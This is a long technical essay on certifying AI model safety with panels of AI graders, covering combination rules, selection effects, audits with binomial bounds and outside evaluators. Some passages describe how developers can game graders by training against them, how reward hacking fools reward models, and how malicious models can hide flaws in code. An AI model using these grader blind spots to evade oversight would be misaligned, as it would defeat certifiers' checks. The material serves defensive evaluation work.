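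Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, studied US corporate bonds from 2000 to 2008, when the usual rule was to take the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all large bonds, and Fitch typically supplied the third rating. Adding a Fitch rating improved a bond's regulatory class in about 25% of cases. Many institutions may not buy junk bonds, and when Fitch had the deciding vote on whether a bond was investment grade or junk, the yield differed by about 0.4 percentage points between its two possible verdicts. Away from that boundary, a Fitch rating had no clear effect on yields.

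Adding Fitch's ratings to those of Moody's and S&P also did not significantly improve predictions of default. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that issuers wanted the third rating mainly for regulatory purposes. They found only suggestive evidence of rating shopping, in which an issuer seeks out the agency most likely to give a good rating. Fitch was unusually optimistic about bonds near the boundary, as we would expect if issuers were shopping for ratings.

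#### When the agencies move their own ratings

The ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis show a different failure. These securities divide the income from a pool of loans or bonds into slices, and the safest slices usually received the top rating, AAA. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA slices that both Moody's and S&P had rated defaulted more often than those that only one of them had rated. If shopping were the only problem, the slices with two ratings should have defaulted less often. Each agency also raised its ratings beyond what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

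No rule for combining ratings could have corrected this, because competition had already made even the harsher rating more lenient. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang analyzed 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned. But the models also underestimated how many loans would default together in a national downturn, so taking the worse of two ratings gave little protection against one.

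Extra ratings do not always lower standards. In *Do Multiple Credit Ratings Pay Off?*, Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld (2015) examined about 154,600 slices of US mortgage securities. They found that when a slice had more than one rating, agencies put more effort into revising their ratings and were better at separating risky slices from safe ones. An AI grader's operator might likewise take more care if it knew others would grade the same model.

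#### Where the comparison breaks down

Defaults among thousands of rated bonds eventually show which ratings were too generous. The Basel standard requires agencies to test a rating method against past data for at least one year, and preferably three, before regulators recognise it. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the rare, severe harms that matter most to a certifier may provide too few cases to check a grader's record.

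Selection is also much easier in AI than in credit ratings. A developer can run thousands of training steps against a grader's scores, far more versions than a company could try on a rating agency. Anyone can create another AI judge by writing a new prompt, whereas only a few established agencies rate most large bonds. The evidence from credit ratings therefore probably understates how far a developer could exploit a badly designed rule.

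### Committing to the panel and the rule

The Basel standard forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings and requires them to use their chosen agencies consistently for each type of loan. But this binds the banks that use the ratings, not the borrowers that commission them. In AI certification, the developer is in the borrower's position, so the certifier should choose the panel and name it before any scores come in. The certifier should also fix in advance $k$ or the tail fraction, the risk limit, the calibration of each grader's scale, the treatment of missing scores and what counts as a separate grader. If a grader drops out, the certifier should use a replacement named in advance or keep that grader's last valid score, because removing the grader can turn a fail into a pass.

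The developer should also disclose every grader it consulted and every version it scored. The certifier can use the number of versions to estimate $K$, which helps show how much of a good score may be due to selection. A related Basel rule requires rating agencies to disclose when they give a preliminary rating before anyone hires them for the final one.

Adding every disclosed score to the k-sum would be a mistake, though, because it would penalise developers for testing their models thoroughly. With nine independent graders and a standard deviation of 10 points, noise alone raises the average for $k = 3$ by about 10 points, and with 18 graders it would raise it by about 14. It would be better to calculate the result from the official panel alone and investigate any alarm that another grader raised during development.

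Some official graders should stay out of development so that the developer can't train against them or choose versions by their scores. This conflicts with naming the panel publicly, but the certifier can instead leave the list with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of the list combined with a long random number. The hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the list but would no longer match if anyone changed the list.

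Keeping a grader secret is not enough if it tends to make the same errors as the others. In the opening example, if a developer picked the version with the lowest mean score from 100 equally dangerous ones, the mean would understate that version's risk by 19 points on average. A held-out grader whose errors had the same 0.5 correlation with those of each other grader would understate it by about 17 points, even though the developer never saw its score. Averaging nine graders removes most of their individual errors, so the developer is mainly selecting on the error they share. With a correlation of only 0.1, the held-out grader would understate the risk by about 3 points.

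Eisenstein and colleagues saw this pattern when they used one reward model to choose the best of several answers. Other reward models that shared its pretraining overrated the chosen answer, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower. A separate language model without access to the preference data also detected more reward hacking than a large reward model trained on that data. So held-out graders should come from different base models and data, or use different methods, such as human red-teaming.

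*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing how well exploits transfer between a panel's graders, as well as how often the graders agree. A certifier could train a small model to lower the scores of half the graders and check whether the scores from the held-out half also fall. If they do, and human experts find the model no safer, the held-out graders share the weakness and the certifier needs different ones. The certifier should repeat the test periodically, because a developer learns something about the held-out graders even from a pass or fail verdict, and one who resubmits often enough can begin to select against them too.

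## How to allow for shared error with outside evidence

The certifier cannot use the panel's scores alone to detect an error that all the graders share, so it needs an anchor, an outside measurement of true risk. The most common anchor is a set of expert labels for a sample of the model's responses. The certifier can use these labels to put an upper bound on how often the whole panel misses a danger, then raise the k-worst average to allow for those misses.

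### Auditing cases that every grader called safe

Many review schemes send experts only the cases on which graders disagree. This saves work, but it can never find a danger that every grader misses, because without disagreement the case isn't sent to an expert.

Suppose nine graders check 10,000 responses. All nine call 9,600 of them safe, and at least one grader flags each of the other 400. If 100 of the 9,600 are unsafe, experts who review only the flagged responses will find none of those 100. Experts who review 300 of the 9,600, chosen at random, have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

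Discarding disputed cases can make matters worse because, as Afrin and Shihab point out, it may remove the difficult cases on which individual graders err and keep those that all graders confidently get wrong.

A certifier can still send disputed cases to experts, as long as it also sends a random sample. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The paper sets the threshold using a random sample of cases with known answers, including cases where the judge was confident. The scheme's guarantee about how often the judge's verdicts are wrong depends on that sample. Checking only the uncertain cases would not show how often the confident verdicts are wrong.

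The certifier should draw the audit sample after the graders have finished, and the experts should not see the graders' scores. The certifier can sample unanimous and disputed cases at different rates, provided it weights the results by the size of each group.

### Bounding the all-miss rate

To measure the all-miss rate, the certifier needs confirmed unsafe cases that someone found without the panel's help. If the cases came from the panel's own alarms, each would be a case that at least one grader had caught, so the measured rate would be zero no matter how many other unsafe cases the whole panel had missed.

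Suppose the certifier has 300 such cases and at least one grader flagged each of them. The observed all-miss rate is zero, but the true rate, $\mu$, could be higher. If $\mu$ were 2%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases would be only 0.2%. The 95% upper limit is the value of $\mu$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-\mu)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad \mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.99\%.$$

If all the graders had missed three of the 300 cases, the limit would be the rate at which three or fewer misses have a 5% chance:

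$$\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{300}{j}\mu^j(1-\mu)^{300-j} = 0.05, \qquad \mu = 2.6\%.$$

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, method. It works for small counts, unlike the usual normal approximation, which gives an upper limit of zero when there are no misses. A safety certifier needs the upper limit. Chen used the same method for the joint failures of 67 models, but needed the lower limit because he was asking how much combining the models could gain at most.

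The number of cases needed rises quickly as the target rate falls. With no misses, it takes 59 cases to reach a limit of 5%, 299 to reach 1% and 2,995 to reach 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same population as future dangers. Near-copies are not independent. If the 300 cases are 30 requests with ten wordings each, and the graders always catch or miss all ten wordings together, the certifier has only 30 independent cases and the limit is 9.5%. The limit also stops applying when the dangers change, for example because a developer has trained a new model against the panel. If the certifier adds a grader to catch the misses from one audit, the new panel needs fresh cases, because the certifier chose that grader for its success on the old ones.

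A random sample of responses that every grader called safe can usefully limit the model's overall rate of unsafe responses, but a tight limit on the all-miss rate may require a much larger sample. In the example with 10,000 responses, suppose experts confirm that 200 of the 400 flagged responses are unsafe, and find nothing unsafe in a random 300 of the other 9,600. The 0.99% limit then applies to the 9,600, which could include up to 95 unsafe responses. The model's overall rate of unsafe responses is therefore at most 2.95%, which may be all the certifier needs to know. But the all-miss rate could still be as high as 95 out of 295, or 32%. To lower that limit to 1%, the experts would have to review about 6,100 of the 9,600 and find nothing unsafe.

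Random sampling is an efficient way to bound a model's overall risk, but when unsafe responses are rare, it takes many samples to bound the all-miss rate. Collecting unsafe cases from human red-teaming or from models with planted behaviours works better for that.

### Adding an allowance to the k-worst average

For the item-by-item maximum rule, the all-miss limit gives the allowance directly. Let $U$ be the share of responses that at least one grader flagged. The panel flags at least a share $1-\mu$ of the unsafe responses, so $U \ge (1-\mu)t$ and

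$$t \le \frac{U}{1-\mu}.$$

If $U$ is 30% and the limit on $\mu$ is 2.6%, the true risk is at most 30.8%.

When $k$ is larger, a danger that only one grader finds counts for less, so the all-miss rate doesn't capture everything the rule leaves out. The certifier can instead measure the whole gap between the $k$-worst average and the truth, which requires a random audit of all responses, both flagged and unflagged.

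First, find the $k$ graders with the highest overall scores, using every response and not just the audited ones. For each audited response $j$, let $y_j$ be 100 if the experts call it unsafe and 0 if they call it safe, and let $a_j$ be the average score from those $k$ graders. Over all the responses, $y_j$ averages to the true risk and $a_j$ averages to $A_k$. The average of $d_j = y_j - a_j$ over a random sample therefore estimates how far $A_k$ falls below the true risk. With $M$ audited responses, the allowance is

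$$\text{allowance} = \bar d + 1.645\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(d)}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The second term covers sampling error, and adding the allowance to $A_k$ gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true risk.

#### A complete example

Nine graders each label 10,000 responses as safe or unsafe. They flag 29%, 28%, 27%, 26%, 25%, 24%, 23%, 22% and 21% as unsafe, the same scores as the closely agreeing panel in the earlier example. With $k = 3$, the k-worst average is $(29 + 28 + 27)/3 = 28$, so the model passes at a limit of 40.

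Experts now review 300 responses chosen at random from the 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the three harshest graders agreed with each other on all 300 and flagged 84 of them. The table shows two possible audit results.

| | Panel with a blind spot | Accurate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses the three graders missed | 60 | 6 |
| Safe responses they flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Experts' estimate of the true risk | 45 | 27 |
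| Average gap, $\bar d$ | +17.0 | −1.0 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Allowance | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| k-worst average plus allowance | 49.3 | 29.1 |
| Verdict at a limit of 40 | fail | pass |

The average gap is the number of misses minus the number of false alarms, as a percentage of 300. The panel's scores are the same in both columns, so only the audit distinguishes the two models.

A larger $k$ would give a lower k-worst average, but the gap measured in the audit would then be larger, and the allowance would offset the decrease. With a good audit, the choice of $k$ matters much less for the model's average risk. The allowance can be negative if the panel is too harsh. A cautious certifier could then set it to zero, so that an audit never lowers the panel's score.

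The audit's expert labels alone would give the accurate panel's model an upper limit of 31.2 instead of 29.1. Adding the panel halves the margin for sampling error, and doing that without the panel would take about four times as many expert labels. For the panel with a blind spot, the expert labels alone would give a limit of 49.7 instead of 49.3, so the panel's 90,000 labels add almost nothing.

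The formula fails when the experts and the graders agree on every audited response, because all the gaps are zero and so the allowance is too. The certifier should then use the binomial limit. With no missed responses among 300, the missed share could still be as high as 0.99%, so the allowance should be about one point.

#### Related statistical tests

This calculation is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take a different approach and model the judge's errors explicitly. They use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's detection rate, $D$, and its false-alarm rate, $F$. A limit $L$ on the true rate of unsafe responses then becomes a limit on the rate at which the judge flags responses:

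$$L' = F + (D - F)L.$$

They lower $L'$ further to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of $D$ and $F$, and certify the model only if the judge's rate is below the result.

Their formula gives the same verdicts in the worked example when the three harshest graders are treated as one judge. The panel with a blind spot caught 75 of the 135 unsafe responses and flagged 9 of the 165 safe ones. If the true risk were 40%, this panel would flag only 25.5% of responses, and allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to 22.1%. The panel flagged 28%, so the model fails. For the accurate panel, the threshold is 37.0%, so the same 28% passes.

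Feng and colleagues prove that this test is more powerful than one that uses the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. They also found that all the practical methods they compared did worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two error rates to estimate how often a model fails. Both methods assume that the human labels are correct.

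A certifier who estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping (recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data) should keep all the labels for each response together, because the graders labelled the same responses and so their sampling errors are linked. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, using a compliance score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. When they resampled the three parts separately in simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 80.2% of the time in the worst case. When they resampled the parts together, the figure was at least 94.1%.

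### Using two anchors

Expert labels contain errors too, and these can look like shared error among the graders. When a certifier measures every grader against the same labels, any mistake in those labels affects every grader's measured error.

Afrin and Shihab show how a second anchor can remove this effect. Let $e$ be the panel's error on a response, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the two anchors. The panel's measured errors are $e - \eta_1$ and $e - \eta_2$, and their covariance is

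$$\mathrm{Var}(e) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, only $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one very noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

The formula also shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. If the anchors tend to make the same mistakes as each other, the last term is positive and the certifier overestimates the panel's error. It is more dangerous for the anchors to share the panel's blind spot, because the two middle terms then lead the certifier to underestimate the error. An anchor that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would make the panel look perfect. Like correlation, this method misses leniency that is the same everywhere, so the certifier still needs the audit.

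Afrin and Shihab's theorem for rules such as the k-sum turns the two-anchor estimate into a certified upper bound on how much selection can inflate the score of the best of $K$ responses. The method compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated variance.

The real-data test used school mathematics problems, with the answer key as a perfect first anchor and a separate reward model as the second. With 80 pairs, the median estimated variance was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of responses, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one the width of the scale already guaranteed. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

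Good pairs of anchors are also hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality there. Anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a human reviewer, are more likely to have unrelated errors.

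### Separating shared bias with CARE

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove shared error without outside labels by making assumptions about its structure. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers, that affect several judges at once.

CARE needs scores for many responses. It inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores to find which judges remain linked after accounting for all the others. It then splits the inverse into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly. Another version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups and uses the patterns across the groups to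 separate quality from a confounder.

On 12 public datasets, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. On the dataset with that largest reduction, it reduced error by only about 9% compared with averaging, so the 26.8% figure overstates CARE's advantage over a good simple rule.

CARE's results on safety-related tasks are mixed. On online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, its better version was 77.8% accurate, against 69.1% for majority voting. On picking the safer of two responses, its better version scored 73.1%, above averaging at 71.7% but slightly below MACE, a 2013 method for combining labels, at 73.5%.

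Afrin and Shihab included CARE in their test of five judges choosing answers to mathematics problems and found no gain over the plain average. Kohli's nine-judge study also found that reweighting judges recovered little of the loss caused by shared error.

CARE fails if quality isn't the strongest factor the judges share. If safety judges mainly share a tendency to overlook disguised requests, CARE could treat that tendency as the quality signal and give more weight to the judges that show it most. The theory also requires the hidden factors to be independent and to affect the judges in nearly unrelated patterns. The three-group version requires the groups to be independent once the hidden factors are accounted for, which is a strong assumption for models with similar training data. Like the two-anchor method, CARE does not detect leniency that is the same everywhere.

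Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor represents quality. This is sensible, but it means a certifier would still need an anchor, so CARE could not replace an audit. It could help the certifier get more out of one.

### Protecting the cases where experts disagree

An audit can give a good average result even if the errors are concentrated in disputed cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies this problem in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should have a clear enough view of the anatomy to avoid injuring the bile duct. The paper's AI system analyzes the video and either confirms that the surgeon has achieved this view or flags the case for further checking.

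Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. The view counted as insufficient if most of them rejected it on any of three criteria. An insufficient video counted as disputed if one expert had accepted it on every criterion.

The standard approach sets the threshold so that the system wrongly confirms about 10% of insufficient videos on average. In a test on 300 videos from 18 countries, the system wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos (10.5%), close to the target. But it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the 199 that no expert had accepted (8.5%).

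A better AI model may not help, because if it learns to detect what experts see, it will give high scores to videos that some experts would accept. Xiang and colleagues prove this for panels drawn at random from a larger pool of experts. Among all rules with the same average rate of wrong confirmations, the one that confirms the most good videos also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones.

To fix this, they enforce the 10% limit separately for disputed videos, for each of several countries and equipment vendors, and for confirmations that come too early. The method starts at the strictest threshold, counts the wrong confirmations in each group, and keeps relaxing the threshold as long as an exact binomial test shows, with 90% confidence, that every group's rate is at most 10%. With 135 disputed videos for calibration, this allows at most eight wrong confirmations in that group, or 5.9%.

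On the test videos, the stricter rule wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed cases. The 95% upper limit on that rate is 15%, so the test alone doesn't show that the rule meets its 10% limit. The rule also cut the share of good videos that the system confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. Seven of the system's 15 confirmations were still wrong, mainly because most of the videos were insufficient to begin with.

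A safety certifier could use this method to set a separate limit for cases where the graders disagree, or for each type of harm. The calibration set must contain enough cases from every group. Even with no errors, it takes 22 cases from a group to show with 90% confidence that its error rate is at most 10%, 45 cases for 5%, and 230 for 1%.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases and are independent of each other. In this study, disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient ones in the calibration set but 16% in the test set, and videos from the same hospital were probably related. More importantly for shared error, the study treated the majority vote of three experts as the right answer, so it counted a view as sufficient if all three overlooked a problem. The method protects disputed cases but doesn't address dangers that nobody noticed.

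### Adding a different kind of check

When an audit finds dangers that the whole panel missed, the certifier can look for a new grader that catches them. The most useful candidate is the one that catches the most of those cases without too many false alarms, which matters more than its overall accuracy.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's common-cause example, each of the nine auditors finds 90% of faults. A tenth auditor of the same kind would leave the 4.64% floor unchanged, but a check that found only 40% of faults would cut it to 2.8%, as long as its misses were unrelated to the auditors'. A much weaker check can therefore lower the floor more than another strong auditor would.

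One option is a deterministic test, such as a program that reads an AI agent's transaction log and checks whether the agent sent money without permission. The agent's explanation might persuade an AI judge but would not affect the program. However, the program can find only the problems its author thought of. A human expert can notice unexpected problems but costs much more per case.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding cheap scoring programs to a panel of AI judges, an idea from their earlier workshop paper, *From Many Voices to One*. GPT-4o wrote 30 programs that scored features such as readability, relevance and safety. With eight of them added, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than majority voting's. Some of that gain came from CARE itself, which had beaten majority voting by 11% on the same dataset without the programs. The researchers also needed labelled data to choose which programs to include.

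A k-worst average can dilute the evidence from a new check. Suppose a human expert joins the nine graders on the closely agreeing panel, finds a real danger, and gives the model a 60. With $k = 3$, the result is $(60 + 29 + 28)/3 = 39$, and the model still passes at a limit of 40. If the certifier adds a check because the other graders can't detect some danger, an alarm from that check alone should stop certification until someone has investigated it.

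### When the anchor is wrong or the danger is too rare

Human reviewers also miss unsafe responses. If they recognise only 80% of them and find none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the unsafe rate rises from 0.99% to $0.99/0.8 = 1.24\%$. The certifier can estimate the reviewers' detection rate by planting known unsafe responses in the sample.

That correction works only if the reviewers spot the dangers the panel missed about as reliably as they spot the planted ones. If neither the graders nor the reviewers can recognise harmful messages in Chinese acrostics, even a very large audit will miss them. Planting a few such acrostics would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to do it. The certifier should therefore choose some reviewers for skills that the panel lacks, and ask people outside the audit team to design some of the planted cases.

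If reviewers wrongly call 1% of safe responses unsafe, a sample of 300 safe responses will produce about three apparent misses, so a second expert should confirm each one before it counts against the panel. When a grader flags a response that the reviewers consider safe, the reviewers should also check the grader's evidence. The grader may be right, as the AI models in Huang and colleagues' proof study sometimes were.

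Some dangers are too rare for random sampling. To show with 95% confidence that something happens in no more than one response in 100,000, experts would have to review about 300,000 responses without finding a case. It is more practical to produce the danger deliberately, by having red teams attack the model or training test models with hidden behaviours, as *AuditBench* did. If the panel catches every one of 300 independent cases made this way, its all-miss rate for dangers like them is at most 1%, again with 95% confidence.

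This doesn't show how often the danger would occur in real use, and deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. If the certifier can neither sample nor reproduce a danger, it has no evidence from which to calculate an allowance. Adding an arbitrary number of points to the score would only make it look as though someone had measured the risk.

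## How to turn the combined score into a published verdict

A certifier who has a combined score, a risk limit and an audit can pass the model, fail it, or withhold a verdict until there is more evidence. Others can check that decision only if they can see the separate scores, the rule and the audit results.

### When to withhold a verdict

An audit gives a range for the true risk, here the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. In the earlier audit of 300 responses, the range was 40.7 to 49.3 for the panel with a blind spot, entirely above the limit of 40, and 24.9 to 29.1 for the accurate panel, entirely below it. If the estimate had been 38 with a standard error of 2.6, the range would have been 33.7 to 42.3, which contains the limit and so justifies neither verdict.

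More expert labels would narrow the range. If the estimate stayed at 38, about 1,400 labels would bring the upper end down to 40. The certifier should set the size of the second sample in advance, because adding labels until the model passes gives it many chances to pass by luck. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, two checks could wrongly pass it up to 10% of the time. Allowing 2.5% for each keeps the total within 5%.

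A certifier should also withhold a pass if one grader has reported a serious danger that nobody has tried to reproduce. It should do the same if there has been no audit, because the graders' shared error could then be any size.

Withholding is easy to overuse because a certifier who withheld every verdict would never overstate safety. Certifiers should therefore publish how often they withhold verdicts. Withholding a verdict also protects nobody if the developer can release the model in the meantime. In that case it works much like a pass, and the developer has little reason to help the certifier reach a verdict.

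### Consensus sampling as a precedent

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, worked out the mathematics of withholding for a related problem. They combine models that write answers rather than graders that score them, and some of the models may be malicious without anyone knowing which. A malicious model could hide a security flaw in code so well that no inspection would find it, so they compare how likely each model was to write the answer.

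The user has $n$ models, assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, and allows up to $r$ tries:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $n$ models would have written that answer.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all $n$, and return the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After $r$ rejections, abstain.

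Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. If each model would write an answer 10% of the time, the method always accepts it. If one malicious model would write an answer half the time and the other two would each write it 0.1% of the time, the method accepts it about 0.6% of the time.

The chance that a single try returns a particular answer $y$ is the chance that a model writes it times the chance that the method accepts it. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ writes $y$, and let $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(n)}(y)$ be the same probabilities from lowest to highest. Then

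$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y) \times \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y)} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

For each answer, the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities is at most the average for any fixed group of $s$ models, including the safest $s$. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that the chance of one try returning an unsafe answer is at most the average risk of the safest $s$ models. With $r$ tries, the chance is at most $r$ times that average. Like the k-worst average, this rule averages the most cautious values, which here are the lowest because a low probability counts against an answer.

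The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the method abstains after $r$ tries with probability at most $0.9^r$. That is 35% for ten tries and 0.5% for 50. But with 50 tries, the method's risk can be up to 50 times the safe models' average risk. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) points out that this is acceptable only for harms that a safe model would almost never cause. If even the better model has a 5% chance of giving in to an attack, a guarantee that the risk is at most ten times higher, or 50%, is of little use.

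The method abstains when models disagree, but Kalai and colleagues state that it offers no protection if all of them are unsafe. Similarly, a certifier who withholds a certificate only when graders disagree would still pass a model whose dangers they all miss.

When $s = 1$, a single malicious model can force the method to abstain every time. A certifier who withholds a verdict for as long as any objection stands gives a single grader the same power, so there should be a deadline for investigating objections. The method's risk also builds up with repeated use, as a certifier's does when a developer keeps submitting new versions of a model.

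### Whether to combine the scores at all

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that averaging makes people trust a result more than its weakest evidence justifies, which they call trust inflation. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is a respectable 0.79, although fluency and coherence do not make false statements true. They argue that when a failure on one measure undermines the others, the overall score should be no higher than the lowest score. For measures that fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish, they accept rules that give credit for several good results.

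Gilda and Gilda place these rules on a scale of pessimism, where 0.5 is the mean and 1 is the lowest score alone. A k-worst average has a pessimism of $1 - \frac{k-1}{2(n-1)}$, so with nine graders and $k = 3$ it is 0.875. They would use the lowest score by default when safety is at stake, because overrating the evidence then does more harm than underrating it. They object mainly to people who average without saying that they made a choice.

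Rankings on HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford, show how much the choice between mean score and lowest score can matter. On HELM Lite, which covered 54 models and ten tests, the top five models by mean score and the top five by lowest score had no model in common. On HELM Capabilities, which covered 22 models and five tests, they had four in common. The HELM Lite result is less striking than it seems, because a model's lowest score was typically for translation, at about 0.26 on BLEU. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation and rarely approaches 1 even for good translations, so ranking by lowest score was probably close to ranking by translation. Both leaderboards also combine tests of different abilities, not graders of the same risk.

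Gilda and Gilda cap the reliability of evidence from AI judges at 0.70, from controlled human evaluation at 0.95, and from the two combined at 0.70. Adding an AI judge to a good human evaluation would therefore lower the official reliability of the evidence, even if the judge found something new.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, agree that careless averaging creates false confidence, but they want to keep combining scores and make the process auditable. They describe Gilda and Gilda as wanting to stop combining scores altogether. This overstates the disagreement, because Gilda and Gilda ask only that the rule for combining scores be declared and chosen with care.

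Lu and colleagues mainly studied AI systems that find relationships between people, places and other entities in documents. They report that changing the scoring method, for example by using a corrected answer key, reversed the ranking of two systems in 13 of 57 comparisons. They propose declaring the possible scoring methods in advance, measuring how often they disagree, certifying results that are stable across the methods, and hedging the rest. When they applied this to 17 AI judges and 49,938 head-to-head comparisons of answers, 12.25% of the leaderboard comparisons needed a hedge, which is a form of withholding a verdict.

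A declared rule lets outsiders check what the certifier did, which they can't do if each reader combines the scores privately. The rule can still be bad, though. Lu and colleagues found that their guarantee against wrong decisions failed on contested comparisons, where it would have been most useful. They also train their system towards the median result of the scoring methods. A median can discard a correct minority, so Gilda and Gilda's default is better for a safety panel.

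A certifier can also withhold too many verdicts. One rule that Lu and colleagues discuss pooled the ties from every scoring method. It covered 89% of the reversals, but its false-tie rate was 72% to 91%. A certifier who withheld a verdict whenever some value of k would change it would probably have a similar problem. It is better to base the verdict on the k chosen in advance and publish the results for the other values.

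#### Separate scores and investigated dissents

Another option is to publish the scores separately and let others combine them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, doubted that any universal way of combining results could satisfy all preferences. With separate scores, a hospital and a software company can weigh the same evidence differently, and both can see when only one grader reports a problem. But a regulator still has to decide whether a model may go on sale, and a developer with nine separate scores can advertise only the best three.

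More evidence can settle some dissents without a rule. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed after seeing more. It published both the original and updated reviews, so readers can see what changed. A k-sum could have recorded METR's first view but could not have shown which evidence was missing.

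Lu and colleagues' judge data also support investigating disagreements. They checked contested comparisons against human labels and attributed 65% to judge error rather than real ambiguity. An investigation could resolve many such cases, although it takes far more work than applying a formula.

These approaches work well together. The certifier can investigate serious dissents first, apply a declared worst-score rule to the scores that remain, and publish every score next to the verdict.

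### What evaluators publish now

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a public dashboard that rates 18 models on these risks, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Each model gets four altered versions of an item and one simulated work scenario. The score excludes the original version because models may have seen it in training.

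Users can switch between an average over these five conditions and a worst case, which takes the lowest score on each item and then averages over items. On this dashboard, higher scores mean safer models. Switching to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

Chance could explain much of that drop. If a model responded safely 90% of the time under each of five conditions, independently of the others, its average score would be 90 and its worst-case score 59, a 31-point drop even though no condition is harder than the rest. The worst-case score is still useful if an attacker could try five versions of a request. However, in a human check, only 83% of sampled alterations kept the original harm, so some of the lowest scores may come from items that no longer test the same thing.

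The dashboard takes its worst case over test conditions, not graders. Two AI judges independently score the responses that need judgement, and the paper's main text gives no rule for when they disagree. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. A certificate should therefore state its limits next to the score.

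#### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR staff began working at Anthropic in October 2026 with access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes its own results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

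In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements are public, and averaging them would have hidden the concern about the threshold.

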